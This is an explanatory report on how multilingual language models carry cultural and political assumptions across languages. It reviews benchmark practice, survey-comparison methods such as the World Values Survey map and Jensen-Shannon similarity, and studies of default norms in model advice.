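# Cultural and political assumptions in language models that support a given language

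## What it means to support a language

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text, then trained further to answer requests. Large commercial models now write well in dozens of languages, and people use them in those languages for schoolwork, health questions, politics and family advice. Answers on these subjects rest on assumptions about who makes decisions in a family, whom people should obey, or which governments are legitimate. Those assumptions can belong to a society other than the user's, even when the answer's language is faultless.

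In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, Barkin (2026) describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply was in perfect Indonesian and a suitable tone, but it advised the friend to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than thirty years, contrasts this advice with the consensus-building and family harmony that tend to matter more in Indonesian social life. The story is second-hand and has no transcript, so it can't be used to estimate how often such replies occur. It is still a useful example because Barkin's objection is to the advice rather than the Indonesian.

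### How developers make a multilingual model

Developers rarely build a separate model for each language. In pretraining, the first stage, a single model learns to predict text in many languages, most of it collected from the web. According to *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a primer from the Center for Democracy & Technology, this approach is attractive because the model learns connections between languages, so patterns from a language with plenty of text help it in a language with little. A model trained on a lot of text in many languages, including Hindi, may handle Hindi better than one trained only on Hindi. But the model carries over associations as well as grammar. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of a model that links "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word for dove, *uso*, can be an insult.

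The amount of text available varies widely between languages. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but little presence online. The public figures for training data are older. According to Barkin's essay in Asia Times, English made up about 89.7% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2, and other languages made up about 5% for Llama 3. The major commercial developers publish no equivalent breakdown.

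In post-training, the later stages of training, developers use example answers, ratings or written principles to shape how the model answers. This material is smaller than the pretraining data and covers different subjects. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from public datasets for cultural content such as customs, holidays, local facts and opinions. About 65% of the sampled web text for pretraining had such content, compared with 12% of a widely used set of instructions, 18% of a set of rated answers and under 1% of a set for training step-by-step reasoning. Some of that drop comes from the method, since the tagger read whole web documents but only the prompts in the post-training sets. Human annotators also agreed rather weakly on what counts as cultural. Almost nine-tenths of the reasoning set is mathematics, which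 helps explain its very low share. Still, a model whose final training is mostly on mathematics, code and general helpfulness has few chances to learn how advice differs between societies.

### What developers test

"Support" has no agreed meaning in the industry. Google describes its open Gemma 4 models as supporting more than 35 languages after pretraining on more than 140, but the page for one of them, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, lists multilingual support in over 140. Meta uses the term more strictly. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists twelve supported languages for Llama 4, including Indonesian and Arabic. The model was pretrained on 200, but Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page puts use beyond the supported languages out of scope unless other developers train the model further and take responsibility for the result.

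When developers publish evidence that a model supports a language, they often use scores on a translated version of MMLU, a long multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. MultiLingual's *GPT-5* article reports that OpenAI had professionals translate the test into 13 languages for GPT-5. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page uses Global-MMLU, which extends the test to 42 languages, and gives each score as a percentage of the same model's score in English. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4% in Indonesian and 98.5% in Yoruba; the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 97.1% and 87.0%. The page mentions culture once, in a reminder to developers to consider it.

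These are good scores on a sensible test of whether a model's abilities survive a change of language, but they are weak evidence about anything local because the questions reflect the place they came from. *Global MMLU* (2024), which introduced the 42-language version, found that 28% of the original MMLU questions require knowledge of a culture, region or dialect. Of these culturally sensitive questions, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and nearly three-quarters of the Western ones required knowledge of the United States. A model can therefore earn part of its Indonesian score by answering questions about America in Indonesian. *MSQA* (2026) instead uses 1,064 questions that originated in eleven language groups rather than being translated. It uses the term "Illusion of Cultural Alignment" for fluency that masks a lack of local knowledge.

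### Four things inside one claim

The usual tests miss more than local knowledge. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) divides the cultural side of language technology into form and style, common ground (the knowledge speakers can assume they share), "aboutness" (what people care to talk about) and values. A slightly different division is more useful for judging a claim that a model supports a language: its command of the language, its knowledge of the society, its manner, and the values it expresses by default.

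Command of the language means grammar, vocabulary and idiom. Knowledge of the society means its laws, institutions, foods, holidays and history. Manner is how people phrase things to each other, and it can be wrong even when the grammar is correct. Hershcovich and colleagues note that a Polish speaker can politely offer help in the imperative, but the same form would sound rude in English. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) gives the example of Japanese, in which a writer shows respect by adding *-san* or *-sama* to a surname. A value default is the position a model's answer reflects when the user hasn't stated one.

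Suppose a young woman in Yogyakarta writes, in Indonesian, that her parents want her to turn down a job in Jakarta and stay near them, and asks how to reply. The model answers in natural Indonesian. It suggests waiting until the family gathers for Lebaran, the holiday at the end of Ramadan, and drafts a message that addresses her parents respectfully and comes to the point slowly. The answer shows command of the language, knowledge of the society and the right manner. Yet all of the advice treats the decision as hers alone and her parents' wish as an obstacle to get around politely, though she never said so. Another answer might have treated the parents as parties to the decision, or asked how her family usually settles such things. A translated exam would not detect this difference, and a native speaker checking the Indonesian would find nothing to correct.

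Tests also show that a model can describe a culture's values correctly when asked and still not apply them by default. In experiments that Barkin recounts in Asia Times, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were tested on *malu*, a word usually translated as "shame" or "embarrassment". Anthropologists describe something nearer to a shared awareness of one's place among other people, which a person might feel on speaking out of turn before elders. All three models included this social side when asked to define the word. But when Barkin gave them scenarios that merely used it, they treated *malu* as a private emotion, and one typical reply recommended self-reflection and confidence-building. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues found the same pattern more generally in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. Models often give English-centred answers in other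 languages, but their answers become markedly more local once the prompt states the cultural context.

Models with better language skills do not reliably have values that fit the language's speakers better. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared model answers in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with survey data on national populations. Among Google's Gemma models, those with stronger language skills also matched the surveys better. Among OpenAI's models, that relationship was absent or negative outside English. All of these models are old by now, but the result shows that language skills can improve without a closer match to a population's values.

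Three kinds of value default matter most in the rest of this report. Normality is what an answer treats as ordinary and needing no explanation or defence, such as an adult choosing a job without asking anyone. Authority is a claim to be obeyed or deferred to, which a parent, employer, cleric or state might make. Legitimacy is people's belief that a government, leader, border or institution is rightful.

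### Three kinds of mismatch

A model's assumptions can miss its users in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the same American assumptions turn up in every language, which Barkin calls "epistemological persistence". The largest piece of evidence concerns facts rather than values. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age or the emergency number, in 12 languages and without naming a country. Outside English, about 50% of replies included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected from coincidence (Indonesia, for instance, shares the American drinking age of 21). In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and needlessly added the American one, while in 6.5% the American answer replaced the local one.

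Some evidence suggests that the prompt language does affect the cultural content of answers. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models 20 culturally neutral requests for advice in six languages, then translated all the answers into English. Another language model, used as a judge, could still match most answers to the culture of the prompt language. It is less clear whether the assumptions behind the advice also changed. The judge chose among six labels such as "Indian" or "Chinese", so it could have relied on place names and local institutions, and advice that mentions Lebaran may still assume that the daughter decides alone.

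A different mismatch arises when one state dominates the text in a language, because a model then learns that state's assumptions along with the language. In the web corpus that Sahu and colleagues tagged, 74% of the Portuguese cultural samples that could be tied to a place were about Brazil and 11% were about Portugal. For German, 63% were about Germany and 9% about Austria. A user in Lisbon or Vienna may therefore get answers that rest on Brazilian or German assumptions. The problem is sharper in politics, because a government that scripts much of the news in a language also supplies much of the training text about itself in that language.

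Developers and regulators can also introduce assumptions through written principles, the choice of people who rate answers, or rules about what a model may say. It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether an assumption came from these sources or from the training text. Barkin reports that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, asked about a disagreement at work, tend to advise silence or indirect phrasing to preserve harmony, while Western models recommend speaking directly in private. That difference could come from Chinese text, Chinese raters or a decision by the companies.

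### Where language, country and culture come apart

Most of the large languages are spoken in more than one society, though Danish more or less belongs to one, so the phrase "the user's society", as used so far, is a simplification. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that culture varies greatly among speakers of the same language, and that a fairly homogeneous culture can span several languages, as in the Nordic countries.

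Spanish is the official language of some twenty states. Sahu and colleagues found that Spain accounts for 32% of the Spanish cultural samples with a known place, and Mexico and Argentina for 13% each, although Mexico has more than twice Spain's population. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that, among Spanish-speaking places, models' answers over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Across languages, places with larger populations were better represented, but population size explained only about 40% of the variation. A Honduran who asks about a rule in Spanish may well be given another country's rule.

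No single country is similarly dominant in Arabic. Egypt has the largest share of the samples at 19%, followed by Saudi Arabia at 11% and Morocco at 6%. Family law, the standing of clerics and the form of government differ across these countries, so a model that blended the countries' values in proportion to their text could end up with a value profile (its positions on many value questions, taken together) that doesn't fit the population of any of them.

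For a minority language, the country is the wrong unit of analysis. Most people in Spain do not speak Basque, and some Basque speakers live in France, so national figures for Spain are a poor guide to what Basque speakers think. Basque speakers also disagree about whether their region should belong to Spain, so any single "Basque" position on that question represents only some of them.

A diaspora speaker's language may not match the law they live under or the outlook they hold. Someone who grew up in Rotterdam and writes in Turkish about a father's wishes lives under Dutch law, perhaps with a family that left Turkey decades ago, and may not share the majority outlook of either country. It is at least as common for people to write in English instead of their first language. The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence needs to be trained on culturally diverse datasets* points out that many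 people whose first language is not English choose to use English models. A user in Jakarta who writes in English gives the model no linguistic clue about Indonesia.

The phrase "the values of a language" is therefore incomplete until someone names a population, even in the Indonesian case. Many people who use Indonesian learned another language first, and Barkin describes family harmony as a tendency. Whether the chatbot's advice was out of place depends on whether the comparison is with all adults in Indonesia, with Javanese villagers, or with young graduates in Jakarta, some of whom might have welcomed it. People within a named population also disagree. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of abortion, which some Danes oppose although it is far less contentious in Denmark than in the United States. An accurate description of Danish views on abortion would therefore include how many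 Danes are on each side.

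## Comparing a model's answers with national surveys

Researchers need to know what a population thinks before they can say that an assumption is foreign to it, and they usually learn this from national surveys. They ask a language model the survey's questions and compare its answers with those of each country's respondents.

### From a survey question to a similarity score

Researchers choose questions from an existing survey and keep its answer options. They ask the model each question, often many times, and calculate the share of its replies that falls on each option. The survey provides the same shares for each country. For each question, researchers use a formula to score how similar the model's shares are to a country's, then average the scores over all questions to get the model's similarity to that country.

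Studies differ in how they get the model's distribution of answers. Some ask the same question a thousand times and count how often the model gives each answer. Others use the probability the model assigns to each option, though this is often unavailable for closed commercial models. Still others ask the model to estimate the percentages itself. These methods measure slightly different things. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp point out in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) that variation across a model's repeated answers need not correspond to variation among people.

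One common formula is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions P and Q lie from their midpoint M:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, while a country's respondents split 40% to 60%. The midpoint is 65% to 35%. The model's sum is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.65) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.35), or about 0.242. The country's is 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.65) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.35), or about 0.186. The average of the two sums is the divergence, about 0.214 bits. Its square root, about 0.463, is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Similarity is one minus the distance, or about 0.54. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no answer in common score 0.

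*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses this last version, one minus the distance. Omitting the square root would give 0.79 for the same answers. Keeping the square root but using natural logarithms instead of base 2 would give 0.61, and the paper's main text does not state the base. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only after checking the formula each one uses.

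The Jensen-Shannon formula also ignores the order of the options. By this measure, a model that always answers "agree" is as far from a country where everyone strongly agrees as from one where everyone strongly disagrees. For ordered options, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the answers would have to move to match. On a four-point scale, the model would be one-third of the scale from the first country and two-thirds from the second. For unordered options, the paper uses total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to switch, which is 0.5 in the yes/no example.

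A third approach is to correlate the model's average answer to each question with a country's average, across all the questions. This shows whether the two score high and low on the same items, but it misses any constant gap between them. A model that scored one point above the Jordanian average on every question would correlate perfectly with Jordan.

### The World Values Survey and its map

Most of these studies rely on the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values and political attitudes. According to *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart began it in 1981 as an extension of the European Values Study, and it now covers more than 120 societies. Interviewers ask representative samples of adults about religion, family, work, trust, morality and government, mostly face to face at home. The seventh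 wave ran mainly from 2017 to 2022.

Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to map the world's cultures on two axes. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. It draws on the importance of God, national pride, whether abortion is justifiable, whether greater respect for authority would be good, and whether children should learn independence and determination or obedience and religious faith. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and participation. It draws on happiness, trust in other people, petition signing, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether order and stable prices matter more as national priorities than free speech and a say in government.

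Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, describe how to rebuild the map. They ran a principal component analysis on the individual answers, a technique that looks for the few weighted sums of the questions that capture the most variation between people. The first two sums became the axes, and the average of its respondents' scores gave each country its point. Applying the same weights to a model's ten answers puts the model on the same map. Its distance from a country is then the ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance:

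$$d=\sqrt{(x_{model}-x_{country})^2+(y_{model}-y_{country})^2}$$

The map is easy to read, but its two axes captured only 39% of the variation in the ten answers. It also uses averages, so a country where everyone chooses the middle of a scale can land on the same point as one where half the people choose each end. The Jensen-Shannon formula would register that difference. The ten questions cover authority well, through respect for authority and obedience in children, and those on abortion and homosexuality bear on what people regard as normal. None is about whether a government or a border is legitimate.

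### Three early studies

Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, with 353 from the World Values Survey and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international polls. They recorded the probability that one of the company's models gave each option. Its answers came closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model had learned mostly from English text, and most of the people who rated its answers during post-training were North Americans.

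They then asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, using the model's own translations, which native speakers had checked. In Russian, the answers stayed closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion. When the model was asked in Turkish whether people should be allowed to call publicly for violent protest, its answer supported free speech, although 57% of Turkish respondents said the government should be able to prevent such statements. Yet when asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, it gave the majority's answer. So the model had some information about Turkish opinion, but asking in Turkish was not enough to elicit it.

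*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result by a different method. The team put the seventh wave's questions to a model identified only as GPT and sampled 1,000 replies to each. After cleaning, the data covered 262 variables and 94,278 human respondents from 65 nations. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and the least similar countries included Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The team then correlated GPT's answers with each nation's average answers. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, this similarity fell as a nation's cultural distance from the United States rose (r = −0.70). It rose with national income per head and with the UN's human development index (r = 0.85 for both).

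Atari and colleagues conclude that the model's psychology is "WEIRD", an acronym for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. But when they broke the survey data down into components, GPT fell outside the human range on the third and fourth. GPT's answers resembled American answers more than Ethiopian ones, but it may be too strong to say that GPT answered like an American.

Later work most often repeats the findings of Tao and colleagues, who placed five versions of GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the cultural map alongside 107 countries and territories. They prompted the models in English to answer as an average human being. They averaged over ten wordings of that instruction for every version except GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, GPT-4-turbo 0.21 from the Netherlands and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.24 from Sweden. All three were farthest from Jordan,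 at distances of 4.10, 4.34 and 5.14.

All five versions leaned towards self-expression. On the other axis they scattered, with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o more secular, GPT-4-turbo more traditional, and the other two near the world average. Newer versions were not reliably closer to the world's populations either. The mean distance to all countries was 2.39 for GPT-3, rose to 3.35 for GPT-3.5-turbo and was back at 2.42 for GPT-4o. (Naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to most countries, though for Finland it made the match much worse.)

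### What newer models show

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) still found a lean towards self-expression when they repeated the test in English on twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including three Chinese Qwen models, fell on its self-expression side. One of the other two, AceGPT, which was built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question on national pride.

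The models differed more than that summary suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent, scored 1.28 on the self-expression axis, against 3.66 for GPT-4o. The two are about 2.4 units apart, roughly the mean distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and the world's countries. These coordinates are rough, because changing only the prompt's tone could move a model by as much as 2.4 units. There is much stronger evidence that all ten models fall on one side of the map than there is for which country any of them is nearest to.

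Wedgwood and colleagues updated the translation experiment, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages. They compared model answers in each language with those of people who had taken the survey in that language. The gaps below are on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, and the last column shows how much the model's answers differed from its English answers.

| Model | Gap to speakers, asked in English | Gap to speakers, asked in their language | Movement from the English answers |
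|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.137 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.309 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.359 | 0.348 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.311 | 0.345 | 0.128 |

Changing the language changed the answers but didn't bring them closer to the speakers' own, except very slightly for Gemini, which also hedged or declined to answer about 15% of the questions. Qwen, the Chinese model, moved away from the speakers' answers more than the others did. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) report something similar for moral and civic questions. The multilingual model they tested gave answers that varied by language but still matched national opinion best in WEIRD countries.

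Models are much better at estimating what a population thinks. Daryani and colleagues gave the ten map questions to four models from 2026 (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5) and asked what percentage of a population would choose each option. Their map uses a smaller scale than Tao and colleagues' map, so distances on the two can't be compared. On the smaller scale, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt named a country, the estimates were 0.15 to 0.24 units from its surveyed position, depending on the model. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' positions.

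Three of the four models overestimated countries' self-expression relative to the survey, and the errors were largest for Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which all have plenty of text online. The error was smallest for Iran. Lack of knowledge therefore can't fully explain the gaps that Wedgwood and colleagues measured, at least for countries whose positions models estimate as accurately as Iran's.

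Results for single questions can also differ from the general pattern, so a model that is close to the Netherlands on the map may answer a particular question very differently from Dutch people. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis, Johnson (2026) tested PaLM, a Google model from 2022, on whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours. The model's answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and farthest from those of the Netherlands.

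### What a match can hide

A national figure does not show which groups within a country disagree. The method of Durmus and colleagues keeps the share of people who gave each answer, while the map reduces a country to one point. Neither separates the answers of Javanese villagers from those of graduates in Jakarta. Durmus and colleagues call their national averages a simplifying assumption and say it is unclear what to do when a country's people disagree.

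The formulas can also give a low score to a model that always gives the same answer, even when most of the country agrees with that answer. Suppose 60% of a country says yes to a question and 40% says no. A model that always says yes has a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.51 to that country. A model that has no position and answers yes or no at random, half the time each, scores 0.91.

Models often settle on one answer to questions that divide the public. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. Among survey respondents, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, four models, including GPT-4o, rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability every time. The study by Wedgwood and colleagues seems to have recorded only one reply per question for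 each model, country and type of prompt. If so, some of the gap in the table was unavoidable, since a single reply can't match a range of public opinion. Their comparison between languages is less affected, because it compares single replies with each other.

It is not obvious that a model should reproduce a country's spread of opinion. A person who asks for advice gets one reply, and would gain little from a model that sided with the parents in six out of ten conversations and with the daughter in the other four.

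Survey results also go out of date. Daryani and colleagues found measurable change between survey waves in 36 of the 40 countries they studied. Indonesia moved along the traditional-secular axis and then back in almost the opposite direction, a reversal that only GPT-5.5 reproduced. A model that matches the latest Indonesian figures may therefore reflect views the public no longer holds, and a model trained on more recent text could score worse because it is more current.

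The hardest problem is that respondents may not say what they think. Someone who lives under a government that punishes dissent has good reason to give an interviewer a safe answer about that government. A model that matches the published figures then matches what people are willing to say, which may differ from their private opinions. No similarity formula can separate the two, and the risk of confusing them is greatest for questions about authority and legitimacy.

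Daryani and colleagues found that missing survey answers were concentrated in politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. They had no data for China on petition signing or the importance of God, and none for Egypt on God, abortion or homosexuality. Tao and colleagues left Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan off their map because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. Their study therefore could not measure how far GPT-4o's answers were from those of people in these countries.

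## What the model treats as normal

A newspaper may write "a female surgeon" but seldom "a male surgeon", because its writers expect readers to picture a man unless told otherwise. Linguists call "surgeon" the unmarked form and "female surgeon" the marked one. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), a study of software that rewrites requests for pictures, describes the unmarked category as the default that needs no explicit signal, and gives whiteness and masculinity as examples from social life. Similarly, in a language model's answer, the arrangements treated as normal are mentioned without comment, while others are explained, defended or labelled.

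### Common, approved and unsaid

The everyday word "normal" mixes judgments about what is usual and what is good. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) reported four studies in which people's sense of what is normal depended on both. A model's answer can contain either judgment, and can also take something for granted without stating it.

Suppose a man in Surabaya asks a model, in Indonesian, what to do about his widowed mother, who can no longer live alone. The answer might include a claim that most families in his position hire help at home, which a household survey could check. It might also include reassurance that he has no reason to feel guilty about choosing a care home. This expresses approval, which researchers could compare with a survey of values. And the answer might cover home help, day centres and care homes but leave out the option of her moving in with him or one of his siblings.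 That list reflects an assumption that a household is a couple and their children, although it contains no claim that anyone could check.

What is common in a country, what people there approve of, and what a model's advice assumes can differ. Bribery may be common in a country where nearly everyone condemns it, and a model can state both facts and still give advice that assumes an honest official. Most of the survey comparisons in this field measure only approval.

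Models may also confuse what is common with what is approved. In *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average and the ideal amount of 36 quantities, such as daily hours of television, and then for the first number that came to mind. That number fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of them. This is weak evidence, because the ideal was below the average for 30 of the quantities, so almost any small number would have landed on the ideal side, and 32 of the model's numbers lay between 2.4 and 6, including 3.7 calories a day. A second experiment, which is more convincing, used an invented hobby called "glubbing". The team gave the model a hundred people's hours with a grade for each, and the number that "came to mind" shifted towards the hours with better grades, although the model could report the true average. So when a model is asked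 whether something is normal in a place, its answer may partly reflect whether the thing is considered good.

### Finding a default that nobody states

One way to find what a model treats as normal is to look at what it labels or explains. *Marked Personas* (2023) had models describe imaginary people and found that they used neutral, everyday words such as "good" for white people, but set several other groups apart with words such as "culture", "traditional" and "heritage". *CULTURE-GEN* (2024) found the same pattern with countries. Models wrote of "traditional Algerian cuisine" and explained local terms in brackets, as if for readers from elsewhere. In *InsideOut* (2025), five models wrote interview scripts set in ten cultures. They wrote almost entirely as insiders for the United States, where only 6.5% of GPT-4o's scripts took an outsider's stance, but less consistently so for the other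 nine cultures.

Another way is to compare what a model writes when no culture is named with what it writes when one is. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had Gemini 3 Flash produce metaphors for time, death, success, family and freedom. It wrote 20 for each idea under each of six conditions, five that named a country and a default that named none. They measured how similar the metaphors were in meaning. Although all the output was in English, the default was not consistently American. For death, the default metaphors were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. For family, there was no significant difference between the United States and any other country, and for success, the default was closer to Japan. Because the experiment used only English, it can't show what the default would be in Indonesian or Arabic.

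Naming a country also often narrowed the range of the model's answers. Of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, 17 used the same image, a clay pot that shatters so that the air inside rejoins the sky. A user who asks for an Indian answer may therefore get a single symbol of India instead of the variety of views that the default allows for.

The best-known test of defaults in a language other than English is in Arabic. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, collected 628 sentences from Arabic social media, removed one word or name from each, and compiled 20,368 foods, drinks, names, places and other items associated with Arab or Western culture. The title comes from models that suggested alcoholic drinks after a sentence that mentioned Islamic prayer. For each sentence *t*, the team compared every Western item *b* with every Arab item *a* and counted how often the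 model thought the Western one likelier:

$$\text{score}(t)=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(a,b)\text{ with }P(b\mid t)>P(a\mid t)}{\text{number of all pairs }(a,b)}$$

Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to an item as the missing word. When a sentence clearly called for an Arab item, the score should have been close to 0. It was mostly between 40% and 60%, about the same as for neutral sentences, and even models trained only on Arabic scored no lower than 40%.

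A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the scores show that the models ignored the cultural context. They don't show that the models consistently chose Western items, although later papers often cite them as evidence of a preference for Western culture. The stories the models wrote are better evidence of a default. Characters with Arab names were more often poor and traditional, and many stories opened with a birth into "a poor and modest family", while characters with Western names were more often wealthy or likeable.

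*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up covering nine Asian languages, tested four newer models with downloadable weights. The models rated the Western item as more likely in 30–40% of comparisons, even where it didn't suit the context. The first study covered different languages, so the lower figure doesn't measure progress.

### Claude's answers beside those of 90 countries

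The most detailed study of what models approve of covers a single family of models. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, 55 questions from the World Values Survey. The questions covered morality, gender and family, religion, tolerance of neighbours, politics and the economy, and Pourdavood favoured those on which countries disagree most.

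Claude received each survey question in two forms. In the first, it answered the question directly five times and was told to pick the option that best represented its view. In the second, the question became a request for advice. For example, the item on whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent with a traditional family whose 19-year-old son has just said he is gay. Claude answered each request once with no location and once for each of twelve countries, with the message opening "I'm writing to you from" and the country's name.

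Claude's direct answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (r = 0.861), the Netherlands (0.846) and New Zealand (0.844). The United States came 14th, at 0.769, and Libya last, at 0.284. The order near the top is uncertain because the 95% intervals for Germany (0.77 to 0.92) and the United States (0.63 to 0.86) overlap, but the gap between Germany and Libya is clear. "American" may be too narrow a label for this profile, because it fits northern Europe and the English-speaking countries about equally well.

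On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position fell outside the range of the 90 countries' averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the national averages ran from 1.12 to 9.02. Pourdavood describes this as lying beyond all human populations, a description that is easy to misread because a national average can reach 10 only if every respondent chooses 10. In the country that averaged 9.02, at least half of the respondents must have chosen 9 or 10, so Claude's answer would be unremarkable there. Some gaps are harder to explain this way, such as the one on income equality, where Claude answered 2 and the nearest national average was 4.37. Yet when Pourdavood combined the questions that measure self-expression, Claude scored 1.88, close to Denmark's 1.87.

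The advice requests are closer to ordinary use. A second copy of Claude rated each reply's position on the survey's scale and classified how it gave its advice. Naming a country made very little difference to the position. The ratings differed in 138 of 545 comparisons between replies to the same request with and without a country, and 83 of those changes were towards that country's public opinion. The average shift for a country was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and no country's shift was statistically significant. Claude adjusted its tone and wording, but the mix of firm and balanced replies was nearly the same for Egypt and Nigeria as for Sweden and Germany.

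That mix varied much more by subject. On gender and family, 80% of replies clearly recommended one side. On moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia, only 13% did, while 76% set out several views and then leaned towards one. Claude took a position in both cases, but it treated equality between men and women as needing no defence and abortion as a matter on which people differ. Only 3.5% of all replies left the decision to the user's culture or values.

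Pourdavood chose divisive questions, so Claude would probably look more ordinary on a random sample of the survey. A human coder checked 40 of the 715 replies and agreed closely with the judge (a weighted kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the coder also had a Western background. It is also hard to infer a value from advice. A father who believes homosexuality is wrong may still want to stand by his son, so a reply that tells him to do so is weak evidence that the model considers homosexuality justifiable.

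A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave almost the same survey answers as Sonnet (r = 0.956), but Pourdavood did not test other companies' models. The wording of the instruction did not create the positions either. Without it, refusals rose from 15% to 44%, but Claude's answers were nearly identical on the questions it answered in both conditions. Pourdavood suspects that Anthropic's written principles push the answers to the ends of the scales, but had no version of Claude trained without those principles for comparison.

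### The same advice in six languages

Pourdavood changed the user's country but not the language, and the journalist Kelsey Piper did the reverse. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), Piper wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, some in the survey's words and some as requests for advice. Human translators put them from English into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Piper then asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in all six languages.

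The answers on gender were almost uniform. In every language, the models strongly disagreed that men make better leaders or that a son's education matters more than a daughter's. When a woman asked whether it was her fault that her husband had hit her during an argument, all three models told her it was not, asked whether she was safe and recommended a helpline or support organisation. When a parent who did not "believe in" homosexuality asked what to say to a gay son, ChatGPT in each language advised responding openly and supportively, and suggested that the parent reconsider.

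The reply about the violent husband also shows why agreement on a value doesn't settle what is normal. Few people would object to telling the woman that she is not to blame. But the advice to contact a helpline assumes that one exists where she lives, that it answers in her language, and that she can call without her husband's family finding out. Piper's comparison would not detect a problem with these assumptions, because they were the same in every language.

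Open questions produced more varied answers. Asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance when asked in Chinese, which is evidence against attributing ChatGPT's answer to Chinese culture. Piper concluded that such differences are often random and warned against explaining them by culture too quickly. Three runs per question give little basis for distinguishing random differences from cultural ones. The models were also more likely to refuse borderline questions in English and French than in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese, so counting only the answers would miss some of the variation.

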